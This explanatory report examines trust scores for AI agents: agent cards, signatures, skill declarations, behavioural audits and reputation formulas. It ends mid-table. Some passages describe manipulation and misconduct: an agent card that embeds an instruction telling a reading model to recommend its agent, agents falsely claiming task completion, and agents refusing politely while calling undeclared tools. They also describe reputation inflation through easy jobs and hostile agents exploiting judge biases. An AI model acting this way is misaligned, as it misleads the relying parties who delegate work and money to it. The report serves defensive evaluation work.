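# Trust scores for AI agents: what declarations and track records can and cannot guarantee

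## What a trust score for an AI agent claims

A trust score for an AI agent is a number or grade computed from what the agent or its operator declares about it and how it has behaved in past work. It helps people, companies and other software decide whether to give the agent a task, data, access or money. Lenders use borrowers' credit scores in a similar way, as buyers do with seller ratings.

Several such scores already exist. *AgentAudit* (2026), a testing framework, gives each agent a score from 0 to 100, the weighted sum of ten component scores. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a score for skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. The score combines information about the skill's publisher, the results of code analysis, the community's response and any history of security incidents. Commercial products include an "Agent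 TrustScore" from the identity-checking company Socure. The formulas differ, but each score uses evidence about the past to support relying on an agent or skill in the future.

### What an agent is and why its output varies

An AI agent is software built around a language model. It works in a loop, planning a step, acting through tools and observing the result before planning the next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and returns the results to the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and gains or loses from what it does.

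The same request can lead an agent to different actions on different runs. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each candidate token i it computes a raw score z_i, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature T sets how much probability goes to lower-ranked candidates. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy agent that handles a refund request and has four possible next moves. At T = 1 it looks up the order with probability 64%, escalates the case with 20%, asks for clarification with 14% and denies the request with 2%. More than a third of runs therefore begin with something other than looking up the order. The runs then diverge further, because each action changes what the tools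 return, and the model plans its next step from that. The probability of looking up the order first rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 45% at T = 2.

A language model is non-deterministic, meaning it can give different outputs for the same input. This is true even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions can change the last digits of a sum, and on servers that process requests in batches, that order depends on the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how these tiny differences can swap the top two tokens when their scores nearly tie. An agent's output can also vary because it reads live databases and web pages, which no software setting can keep from changing.

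An agent's results can vary widely between runs of the same task. On *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues ran five agent configurations five times each on 50 long professional tasks. Depending on the model, the result (pass, partial or fail) was not the same on all five runs for 18% to 46% of the tasks. The 46% figure is uncertain, because the same model varied on only 25% of tasks in a larger set of 87. Results also varied on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where 68 of 180 recorded passes came out differently on at least one of the five runs.

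*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines consistency as similar results under identical conditions, and measures it separately for outcomes, for the path the agent takes and for cost. A consistent agent can still perform poorly. A Doubao model, for example, scored 0.10 on all three of its runs at the same reimbursement task. One success shows that an agent can do a job, but estimating how often it succeeds takes many runs.

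### Who needs a score

The relying party is whoever must decide whether to give an agent a task, data, access or money. It is often another agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists four options for an agent with a subtask: do the work itself, pass it to a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, pass it to an outside agent it already trusts, or try a new outside agent. A score matters most for the last option. The paper also proposes market hubs where clients advertise tasks, agents bid for them, and reputation scores filter the bidders.

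A company gateway, by contrast, must decide whether to admit or refuse agents that arrive uninvited. Socure built its product for this case. According to Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* (2026), the score combines three parts, which are the identity of the agent and of whoever is behind it, what the agent is permitted to do, and the risk indicated by the histories of the people and firms behind it. Customers also receive each part separately.

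Much of this demand has yet to arise. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect agents to one another, and that most public-facing agents have narrow roles, such as processing submitted documents.

Relying parties have little other information about an agent. Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security, transparency* reports on the AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 agents. Formal safety and evaluation documents specific to the agent had been published for only four, and there was no third-party testing data for 23. Unvetted software can be dangerous. *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (Riley, 2026) cites findings that 12 to 20% of the skills in repositories for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, and similar tools were intentionally harmful.

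### An unfamiliar invoice agent

Suppose a company wants to hand its supplier invoices to an agent it has never used. The agent comes with a declaration, a machine-readable statement of what it can do and what access it needs. One common file format for declarations is the agent card. According to the declaration, the agent reads invoices and pays the approved ones. Its behavioural history, the record of its past work, shows 200 jobs with no recorded problems. A rating service has combined the declaration and the history into a high score. The company must now decide whether to connect the agent to its bank account.

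Five words that people often use interchangeably need separating here.

*Trust* is the company's own decision. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) draws on Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because of what one expects of that party. Trust depends on who is relying on the agent, under what conditions, and what happens if things go wrong. The company might trust the agent with a $50 stationery bill but not a $50,000 one, even though the evidence about the agent is the same.

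*Trustworthiness* is the property of the agent that would justify the decision. Nobody can observe it directly, and a score is at best an estimate of it.

*Reputation* is what others report about the agent's past conduct. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for the task in hand. An agent can have an excellent reputation and still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job. The distinction is useful, but an agent's history may not be verifiable. The company needs to find out, among other things, whether anyone can verify the 200 jobs.

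*Authentication* establishes who the agent is. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, asks who or what is really on the other end of an agent's transaction and how anyone would confirm it. Answering those questions would still not show how the agent behaves. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that the certificates that secure websites authenticate domains, not conduct, and that decentralised identifiers for agents have the same limit.

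*Authorisation* defines what the agent may do and on whose behalf. An agent with a proven identity and full permission to pay can still pay the wrong supplier.

### From score to reliance, premise by premise

The agent's high score justifies relying on it for the company's invoices only if all of the following are true.

1. **The declaration is accurate.** The agent does read invoices, pays only approved ones and needs no access beyond what it lists.
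2. **The record is true.** The 200 jobs took place and ended as the record shows. Agents' own reports cannot settle this: across 97 tasks, Sediqin and colleagues confirmed false claims of completion on 17 for the most accurate of their five configurations and on 55 for the least.
3. **The record is large enough.** 200 clean jobs are enough to rule out a failure rate that the company could not accept.
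4. **The record belongs to this agent.** *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should be more than a name or a wallet address, and should tie together the operator, the service address, the model or software version, the permitted tasks and the evidence of past behaviour. If the operator changed the model last week, the 200 jobs may describe different software.
5. **The raters are real and independent.** The clients who called the jobs clean are not the operator under other names, and they did not trade good ratings with it.
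6. **The future task resembles the past ones.** Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. 200 one-page domestic bills reveal little about a disputed foreign invoice.
7. **The operator has no better reason to cheat now.** Reid and colleagues describe a strategy of building trust and then defecting when the stakes are high. An operator that behaved well over small sums may have been waiting for a larger one.

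Strength in one premise cannot make up for the failure of another. If the record belongs to an older version of the agent, it makes no difference whether it covers 200 jobs or 20,000. In a weighted sum, however, a high component offsets a low one. *AgentAudit* partly corrects for this by capping the total at 30 when security or either of two other critical components fails badly. Sediqin and colleagues don't use a sum. They accept a benchmark pass only if it meets four conditions: the benchmark's own grader reproduces it, the answer comes from traceable work, the agent made no serious false claim about it, and the result is stable when repeated. Of 84 recorded passes, 19 met all four.

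An auditor with enough access could test the first five premises before the company commits any money. The last two concern future work, so inspecting the record cannot settle them. This is one reason Reid and colleagues distrust inferences from behaviour. A hostile party can easily manipulate the evidence, so they advise treating any unknown counterparty as a possible adversary, however cooperative it has seemed. Tomašev and colleagues expect more from reputation. In their scheme, agents with a strong record work with minimal intervention, and the prospect of losing future income keeps them reliable. The two groups disagree partly because Reid and colleagues are advising on open networks, where no shared rules bind both parties. The rest of the disagreement depends on premise 7 and on whether the operator values a good reputation more than the money it could take.

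### Three kinds of guarantee

A company that wants more than a score may ask for a guarantee. The word covers three different promises.

An **enforced guarantee** is a bound that holds for every output of the agent, because other software blocks whatever would break it. For example, a payment system can reject any transfer above $500, even when the agent is following a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice. This guarantee needs none of the seven premises, but the blocking software must work and must check every payment. The guarantee is also narrow, since it would not stop a $400 payment to the wrong supplier.

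A **statistical guarantee** is a bound on a failure rate that holds with stated confidence if future cases resemble the sampled ones. For example, if an agent completes 200 out of 200 jobs without failure, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1.5% of similar jobs. This bounds the overall failure rate but doesn't establish that the agent will handle any particular invoice correctly. A rate just under 1.5% could still mean about 15 bad payments in the next thousand. A trust score built on past behaviour can offer at most this kind of guarantee, and only if premises 2 to 6 hold.

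An **economic guarantee** is a bound on what misconduct or manipulation costs. For example, an operator might forfeit a $10,000 deposit if someone proves that it stole. If detection is certain, stealing less than $10,000 does not pay. If the operator expects to get away with it half the time, the break-even point falls to $5,000. The guarantee works only on operators who respond to cost. It bears directly on premise 7, but a deposit does not prevent mistakes, such as an honest operator's agent misreading an invoice.

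Some designs combine these. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries on the Ethereum blockchain, matches the check to the value at risk. Client feedback is enough for low-stakes tasks. For high-stakes tasks, validators can repeat the work with their own money at stake, or the agent can supply a cryptographic proof. A finer taxonomy by Hu and Rong, cited in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), lists six bases for trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. Stake provides an economic guarantee, and constraint provides an enforced one. A claim alone provides no guarantee, and reputation provides a statistical one only when the reports behind it are a fair sample of the agent's work.

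## What an agent's own declaration is worth

The invoice agent's operator wrote its declaration and stands to gain if the company believes it. Before relying on the declaration, the company can find out who published it and look for signs of manipulation. With more access, the company can compare the declaration with the agent's code or give the agent test jobs and watch what it does.

### Inside an agent card

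Agent cards are part of the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an open standard for communication between agents that Google released in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation. The operator publishes the card at a standard address on its website, as a file that software can read. Another agent fetches the file, passes its text to a language model and decides whether to hand over a task, without a person reading the card. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, list the 14 fields in version 1.0 of the protocol, eight of them compulsory. Applied to the invoice agent, they work like this:

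| Field | Compulsory | Content | How the company could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | What the operator calls the agent | No check needed; it is only a label |
| description | Yes | What the agent is for, in ordinary language | Give it work and examine the results |
| supportedInterfaces | Yes | Addresses where it accepts requests, in order of preference | Send a request |
| version | Yes | A version number, such as 1.0.0 | Ask the operator what changed |
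| capabilities | Yes | Features of the protocol that it supports | Try them |
| defaultInputModes | Yes | File types it accepts, such as PDF | Send one |
| defaultOutputModes | Yes | File types it returns | Inspect a reply |
| skills | Yes | Each ability, with a description and sample requests | Give it test jobs |
| provider | No | The organisation behind it | Confirm with the organisation |
| documentationUrl | No | A link to instructions | Open the link |
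| securitySchemes | No | Ways for a caller to log in | Try to connect |
| securityRequirements | No | Which of those ways a caller must use | Try to connect without them |
| signatures | No | Digital signatures on the card | Verify them with the publisher's key |
| iconUrl | No | A link to a logo | Open the link |

A program can check many of these fields by connecting to the agent. The description and the skills are harder to check, and they are the fields most likely to persuade the company to use the agent. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a technical reference for the protocol, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept". Despite its name, the capabilities field covers technical features of the connection, not how well the agent handles invoices.

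The declaration has no field for a success rate, a spending limit or the tools the agent uses. Its security fields cover how the company logs in to the agent, not what access the agent will need to the company's systems, so the company would have to ask separately what permissions the agent needs at the bank.

### What a signature proves

An operator can sign its card digitally. The signing software first puts the card's fields in a fixed order with uniform spacing, so that the same content always gives the same text. It then computes a signature from that text and the operator's private key. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, the client's software checks the signature with a public key, which it finds through the signature's header. The check fails if anyone has changed the content since the operator signed it.

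A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed exactly this card. AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for an open-source agent framework, explains that this matters because a client fetches the card before it has any other reason to trust the agent. Someone who altered the card could redirect requests to another server, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. AG2 makes both signing cards and checking signatures optional.

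The company also needs to know that the key belongs to the operator. An impostor who replaced the whole card could sign the new one with a different key and point the header to that key, so the company should learn from some other source which keys to accept. Some clients may not receive a signature. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed card with only five fields, none of which holds signatures.

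Even a signature made with the right key does not show that the text is true. If the card states that the agent pays only approved invoices, but the agent also pays unapproved ones, the signature is still valid.

A capability credential is issued by a third party. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes extending a widely used login standard so that an identity server issues a signed token about the agent. The token names the agent's model and provider, and can list its capabilities and a trust level. It can also include evidence about the running software, which the service relying on the token compares with a known-good reference. This comparison could reveal that the program had been swapped, but not how often the genuine program misreads an invoice.

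*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes testing an agent's claimed abilities and recording proof of the results on a blockchain. The record would be hard to alter, but only as reliable as the test. The IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft internet standard that expired in September, addresses privacy. It would let an agent reveal only some of its capabilities to each client, whereas an ordinary card reveals them all.

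### A declaration as a promise

Promise theory is a way of analysing cooperation between agents that nobody fully controls. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. The theory dates from 2004 and grew out of work on CFEngine, a program for managing data centres. Burgess (2026) applies it to both people and machines in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*.

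In the theory's notation, a sender S offers some behaviour b_S to a receiver R, and R separately promises to accept b_R:

S —(+b_S)→ R  and  R —(−b_R)→ S

Only the overlap, b_S ∩ b_R, can take effect. If the invoice agent offers to pay bills in any currency and the company accepts only domestic payments, the overlap is domestic payments. R then judges for itself whether S has kept the promise, using what it can observe because it cannot see inside S.

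On this reading, an agent card states what the operator intends, and evidence that the agent does it must come from elsewhere. The card is still useful because the company can check the agent's behavior against it. This works better when the card makes a precise promise, such as to pay only invoices that a manager has approved. The company could hardly tell whether an agent had broken a promise to "streamline finance".

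The basic rule also limits what an operator can promise when its agent depends on someone else's software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the 30 agents it surveyed rely mainly on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Among the firms behind these agents, only the frontier AI companies and Chinese developers run their own models. The other firms can promise how their agents will behave only on condition that their model suppliers keep their own promises.

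Burgess also argues for a Downstream Principle, under which the receiver has the final say over the outcome. If a provider breaks a promise, the receiver can blame only its own policy, because it could have arranged an alternative. This is sensible advice for planning, but it seems harsh on a company that an operator has deliberately misled. Burgess leaves blame for such deception to law and social norms. He also accepts that a receiver with no alternative supplier has given up its independence.

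### Checking the text of the card

In a study published in November 2026, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million registered domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people independently labelled each card from its text alone. They agreed on 300 cards and settled the other ten by discussion. They judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

These figures measure how manipulative the cards are, not how truthful. The labellers did not test the agents, so a modest, sensible card could count as benign even if the agent could do none of what it advertised.

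A manipulative card can exploit being read by a language model. The study describes ten techniques for influencing which agent the model selects, misrepresenting what an agent can do, or avoiding detection. One real card, for a cryptocurrency agent, contained an instruction to recommend that agent first, placed within ordinary marketing copy.

The proposed defence, SECCARD, checks a card before its text can affect the choice of agent. It first confirms that the required fields are present. It then uses fixed rules to add up points for warning signs such as hidden characters, suspicious links and unsupported performance claims. A card with 3 to 7 points is labelled suspicious, and one with 8 or more is labelled malicious. Finally, a separate language model assesses the meaning of the text. This model has no tools or memory, so a card that manipulates it cannot make it take any action. The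 rules rated the cryptocurrency card suspicious, while language-model judges rated it malicious.

The researchers tried nine models as the judge. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 that people had labelled suspicious or malicious, but it also flagged 14 benign ones, so more than a third of its warnings were false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged 46% of the benign cards, which would shut out many legitimate agents.

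Because the real sample contained so few bad cards, the researchers also produced ten manipulated versions of each of 60 benign cards. GPT-5.5 detected 97% of the 600 manipulated cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. On another 260 cards, written entirely by a language model, detection ranged from 26% with Mistral Nemo to 92% with GPT-5.5. A relying party that uses this kind of check therefore needs to know which model judges the cards. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

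### Comparing the declaration with the code

Companies rarely have access to the code of an agent that runs on someone else's servers, so they usually can't check it. Skills are easier to inspect because users download the whole package, a folder of written instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent uses these with whatever access it already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these packages match their declarations.

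Their October 2026 study covers 6,309 listings by 2,392 publishers on two marketplaces, skillsmp and ClawHub. The researchers left out the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody uses. A language model read every file in each package and inferred what the package could do, such as run system commands or send data over the network. The researchers also ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and recorded what happened.

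A skill's author can list the tools it uses in an optional field. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 (13%) declared anything there. The researchers compared those declarations with the inferred capabilities:

| Result | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Understated at least one capability | 457 | 59% |
| Overstated at least one capability | 304 | 39% |
| Matched | 166 | 22% |

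The shares add up to more than 100% because 157 listings understated one capability and overstated another. Authors most often left out system commands and network access. A larger share of listings declared something on ClawHub than on skillsmp (18% against 10%), but ClawHub's declarations understated the package more often (88% against 31%).

A skill can declare fewer tools than it uses without being dishonest. The field lists the tools that the agent may use without asking the user each time, and its specification does not require a full inventory. The field also has no way to express access to passwords or other credentials, and 13% of all listings appeared to have such access. Declaring too many tools has a more direct effect, because it removes confirmation prompts for tools the skill does not need.

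Earlier research on phone apps and browser extensions found that developers mostly did the opposite and asked for more access than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. A phone blocks an app from using a permission it has not requested, so leaving one out breaks the app, but a skill can still use a tool that is missing from its list.

The measurements have their own weaknesses. A model inferred the capabilities from the files, and one sandbox session runs only part of a package. Half of the listings appeared able to run system commands, but only about one in twelve did so in the sandbox. The sandbox results do agree with the main finding. Of the 91 skills that made declarations and used a comparable capability, 54 used one they had not declared. Metano Labs, where three of the five researchers work, built the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated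 it.

### Testing the agent's behaviour

AgentTrust, an open-source tool from the software company Red Hat, tests whether an agent keeps to its card. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), published in August, demonstrates it on a weather agent whose card lists one skill, looking up current weather conditions for cities. The tool reads the card and generates three types of test request, or probe:

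- In-scope probes ask for what the card offers, such as the weather in Paris.
- Out-of-scope probes ask for something unrelated, such as scheduling a meeting. The agent should refuse.
- Near-miss probes ask for something that sounds related but falls outside the card. An example is how much snow Boston had last winter, which is a question about historical totals.

A language model acting as judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance. If the tester has access to the agent's internal records, AgentTrust also examines the trace, a log of the tools the agent called. It uses the in-scope probes to identify the tools the agent normally calls, and the judge checks whether each one fits a declared skill.

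The trace can then lower the text score. Suppose the weather agent politely declines to schedule a meeting and the judge gives the reply 0.9. If the agent called no tools, the score stays at 0.9. If it called its declared weather tool anyway, a 50% penalty reduces the score to 0.45. If it called a tool that does not fit its card, such as one that reads email, both the score for that probe and the agent's overall trust score fall to zero. AgentTrust ignores tool calls that fail for technical reasons.

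Red Hat describes three patterns of violation. In *scope leakage*, the agent takes on a request it should refuse. For example, it responds to a question about hiking trails near Denver by calling the weather tool and recommending trails. In *behavioural-textual divergence*, the agent gives a proper refusal but has already used undeclared tools. In *parametric override*, the agent answers a proper weather question from what its model learned in training, without looking anything up. This scores zero because the card implies live data. Violations were most common on near-miss probes.

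When an agent's actions don't match what it says, its reply still looks perfect, and only the trace, the record of what it did, can expose the mismatch. But outsiders such as the invoice company usually see only the agent's replies. The operator could share its traces, but the company would then have to trust that they were complete.

Red Hat acknowledges several other limits. AgentTrust tests single exchanges, not long conversations. For agents with dozens of tools, the in-scope probes may miss some legitimate ones. It detects violations after they happen rather than blocking them. Using one language model to judge another is circular, because the two may share blind spots. A hostile agent could also write replies that exploit the judge's known biases. If the judge wrongly classifies a tool as not fitting the card, a compliant agent could lose its whole score.

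Red Hat's announcement explains how the method works but doesn't report how often it catches a violation or penalises a compliant agent.

### Four levels of verification

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) turns these kinds of evidence into four levels. The level determines when a person must approve an action that the software cannot undo, such as a payment.

| Level | Evidence required | Actions that cannot be undone |
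|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | A person approves each one |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that its effects stay within its declared capabilities | Declared actions go ahead automatically; others may need a person's approval |
| Tested | The signer's statement, plus adversarial tests in which the skill's observable effects exactly match the approved actions in the log | As for declared, but a mismatch during use ends the session |
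| Formal | A machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its declared capabilities | As for tested |

A skill counts as "declared" here only if someone the relying party already trusts has examined it. An operator's signature on its own card would not be enough. By this standard the invoice agent is unverified, so the company's staff would have to approve every payment. Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration.

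The relying party, or someone acting for it, sets the level before the software starts, and the agent cannot raise it during a session. The software also rejects a skill whose signer lacks the authority to grant the level it claims. Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might argue for one small increase after another. A fixed level requires a definite decision, which others can audit and the relying party can revoke.

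The scheme is meant to reduce the number of approvals, since busy people who face constant requests tend to approve them without looking. But it makes the relying party depend on the signer's competence and honesty at the declared level, and on the quality of the tests at the tested level.

### What developers leave undisclosed

Published test results could help a signer or a relying party move an agent up these levels, but developers publish few. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight types of safety information on each of their 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Developers were somewhat more open about performance, reporting capability benchmarks for nine agents.

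Disclosure ranged from information in all eight categories for Claude Code to information in only one for the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus. Business platforms had the largest share of missing entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat agents. All six agents that supported A2A were business platforms, so the products most likely to come with an agent card were in the least documented group.

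The survey covers public information up to the end of 2025, and the researchers did not test the agents themselves. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A developer may have run tests and kept the results private, so a missing entry does not mean that an agent is unsafe. The invoice company would still have to get those results from the operator or run its own tests.

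## Turning behaviour into a score

The invoice agent's behavioural history is a list of events, such as payments, corrections and complaints. Before a rating service can compute a score from it, someone has to decide which events count as good. Paying the wrong supplier is a success if a job is good whenever the payment goes through, but a failure if the right supplier has to confirm the right amount. Suppose for now that all 200 jobs were good and that the service judged them correctly.

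### The beta formula

The simplest score is the share of jobs that went well, which here is 100%. But an agent that had done only one job, and done it well, would also score 100%. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for online marketplaces that takes the length of the record into account. For r good outcomes and s bad ones, it is:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

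The formula follows from a simple model. Suppose the agent has a fixed but unknown probability p of doing any job well, and that one job's result does not affect another's. Before seeing the record, we treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the true value is p, the chance of a particular record with r good jobs and s bad ones is p^r (1 − p)^s. Bayes' rule then weights each value of p in proportion to that chance. The resulting curve is a beta distribution, which gives the system its name.

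The score is the average of p under this curve, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫ p · p^r (1 − p)^s dp ÷ ∫ p^r (1 − p)^s dp

For whole numbers a and b, ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, so the ratio becomes:

[(r + 1)! s! / (r + s + 2)!] ÷ [r! s! / (r + s + 1)!] = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, every agent starts with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one. An agent with no record scores 1/2. The invoice agent's 200 clean jobs give it 201/202, or about 0.995. If the next job fails, the score drops to 201/203, or about 0.990.

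If the model is right, the score is the probability that the next job goes well. The counts can be fractions, so a half-satisfied client can add 0.5 to each. Jøsang and Ismail also describe how to give less weight to feedback from raters with a poor reputation.

### Forgetting old jobs

The model assumes that p never changes, but an operator can replace the language model behind an agent overnight. Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. After each job, the service shrinks both counts and then adds the new result:

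r ← λr + 1 if the job was good, or λr if it was bad

s ← λs + 1 if the job was bad, or λs if it was good

At λ = 1 every past job keeps its full weight, and at λ = 0 only the latest job counts. The service needs to store only two numbers instead of the whole history.

With λ = 0.98, the invoice agent's 200 clean jobs add up to

r = 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … + 0.98^199 = (1 − 0.98^200) / (1 − 0.98) ≈ 49.1

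and its score is 50.1/51.1, or about 0.980. However many jobs it does, r can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50. The effective memory is therefore some 50 jobs, and the score can never rise above 51/52, or about 0.981.

| Record | Score without forgetting | Score with λ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 clean jobs | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| 200 clean jobs, then 1 failure | 0.990 | 0.961 |
| 200 clean jobs, then 10 failures in a row | 0.948 | 0.802 |
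| 2,000 clean jobs | 0.9995 | 0.981 |

Forgetting makes the score respond faster when an agent gets worse. Ten straight failures suggest that something has broken, but without forgetting, the agent still scores almost 0.95.

The drawback is that the score discards evidence. It is almost the same after 2,000 clean jobs as after 200, although the longer record is much more informative about rare failures. Bad conduct also counts for less as more jobs follow it, so a theft 200 jobs ago has less than 2% of the weight of a new one.

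The formula also measures the age of past behaviour in jobs, not days. An agent that pays 50 invoices a day largely replaces its record every few days, while the mistakes of one that pays 50 a year affect its score for years. Jøsang and Ismail suggest choosing λ according to how quickly the agent is likely to change, but a rating service may have no way of knowing that.

### Reporting uncertainty beside belief

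An agent that did two out of two jobs well and one that did 200 out of 200 well both have perfect records. The beta formula gives them scores of 0.75 and 0.995, but an agent that did 149 jobs well and 49 badly would also score 0.75. The same score can describe an agent the company knows almost nothing about and one it knows fails about a quarter of the time.

Subjective logic keeps these cases apart by reporting three numbers, which Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, calls belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). They always add up to 1. A later tutorial, Jøsang's (2016) *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic*, gives the conversion from counts of good and bad outcomes:

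b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The 2 comes from the uniform prior. A larger number would make the result slower to respond to new evidence. To get back to a single score, the service shares out the uncertainty using a base rate, a, which is the probability it would assign to an agent with no record:

score = b + a × u

With a = 1/2, this is the beta formula again.

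| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 good out of 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 149 good out of 198 | 0.745 | 0.245 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 200 good out of 200 | 0.990 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

The base rate makes it even more important to show the uncertainty. If a marketplace has found that 90% of its agents do good work, it could reasonably set a = 0.9. A new agent would then score 0.9 before doing any work, and only u = 1 would show that the score isn't based on any evidence about that agent.

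When two agents have equal scores, Jøsang ranks the one with less uncertainty higher. He cites experiments by Daniel Ellsberg in which most people preferred a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds. But that preference isn't always a good guide to choosing an agent. Jøsang's rule would put the agent with 49 known failures above the newcomer with two good jobs. A company that can run cheap tests might sensibly choose the newcomer, since it could be excellent.

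The uncertainty figure, u, depends only on the number of jobs, so 100 successes and 100 failures give the same u as 200 successes. A forged history of 200 jobs would also give the same u as a real one. Even with a genuine record, the company needs a confidence bound, not u, to work out what failure rate it can rule out.

### Scores built from several measures

Many proposed agent scores combine job outcomes with other measures. In *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) weight and combine completion rate, timeliness, contribution of resources and the consistency of the agent's records. They then apply Bayesian updating and give recent behaviour more weight, much as the beta system does. Their experiments measured how well the wider framework detected attacks and how quickly it ran, but not whether agents with higher reputation scores later did better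 work.

AGTP-TRUST, part of a proposed Agent Transfer Protocol, takes the credit score as its model. Hood (2026) points out in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* that credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax collect evidence about a borrower from many sources and apply proprietary formulas. The industry has standardised the identifiers and the format for exchanging scores, but not the formulas. Hood wants the same arrangement for agents and invites the existing bureaus to take part.

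An AGTP trust score is harder to check than a credit score. A credit score predicts a specific event, failure to repay, and lenders can compare the prediction with what borrowers later do. An AGTP trust score runs from 0 to 1, but Hood defines only three points on the scale: 0 for no trust, 0.5 for neutral and 1 for maximum trust. A score of 0.78 therefore does not mean that 78% of jobs will go well, and it is hard to see what result would prove it wrong. Credit bureaus also receive regular reports from lenders, whereas an agent's clients may never report at all. Jøsang and Ismail had already noted this problem in online marketplaces, where bad reviews were especially hard to obtain.

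Hood divides the evidence into five dimensions, each with its own value from 0 to 1. His example has these values:

| Dimension | Evidence | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | How the agent proved its identity, and the standing of the platform that registered it | 0.95 |
| Attestation | Technical evidence about the software that is running | 0.80 |
| Behavioural history | Breaches of permissions and budgets, correct escalations, time in service | 0.70 |
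| Peer reputation | Reports from other agents and outside authorities | No data |
| Compliance | Up-to-date attestation, response to revocation, cooperation with audits | 0.85 |

The overall score in the example is 0.78, but the average of the four available values is 0.825. Hood does not explain the difference, because he leaves the algorithm to whoever issues the score. Two issuers could give the same agent different scores and both comply with the specification. He also leaves open how to calculate the behavioural history and compliance values, and how to collect peer reports. For peer reports, an issuer could use a method such as EigenTrust, which weights raters by their own reputations.

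Hood recommends that a new agent start in a neutral band between 0.40 and 0.60. This is close to the beta formula's starting point of 0.5 and has the same weakness, since an agent with a long and mediocre record can land in the same band. The individual dimensions would show the difference, but Hood recommends publishing them and does not require it.

He also advises against simple averages. A low value for provenance or attestation should keep the total low, however high the other values are. Suppose an agent scores 0.10 for provenance and 0.95 for attestation, history and compliance. The plain average is about 0.74, a high score for an agent whose origin is almost unknown. An issuer could instead cap the total at the lower of the provenance and attestation values, which would give 0.10.

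This advice conflicts with another of Hood's examples, an agent with no cryptographic proof of identity and a trust score of 0.85. If weak provenance dominated the score, such an agent could hardly score so high. Hood also recommends that issuers publish their algorithms and weights, but he describes the calculation as their intellectual property and a way to compete. A company using the score would need to see the calculation to tell whether the issuer followed Hood's advice.

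### A score with fixed inputs

OpenA2A AIP, another proposed identity protocol for agents, settles more of the calculation in advance. Fane (2026), in *OpenA2A AIP*, lists nine factors and their weights:

| Factor | Weight | Input |
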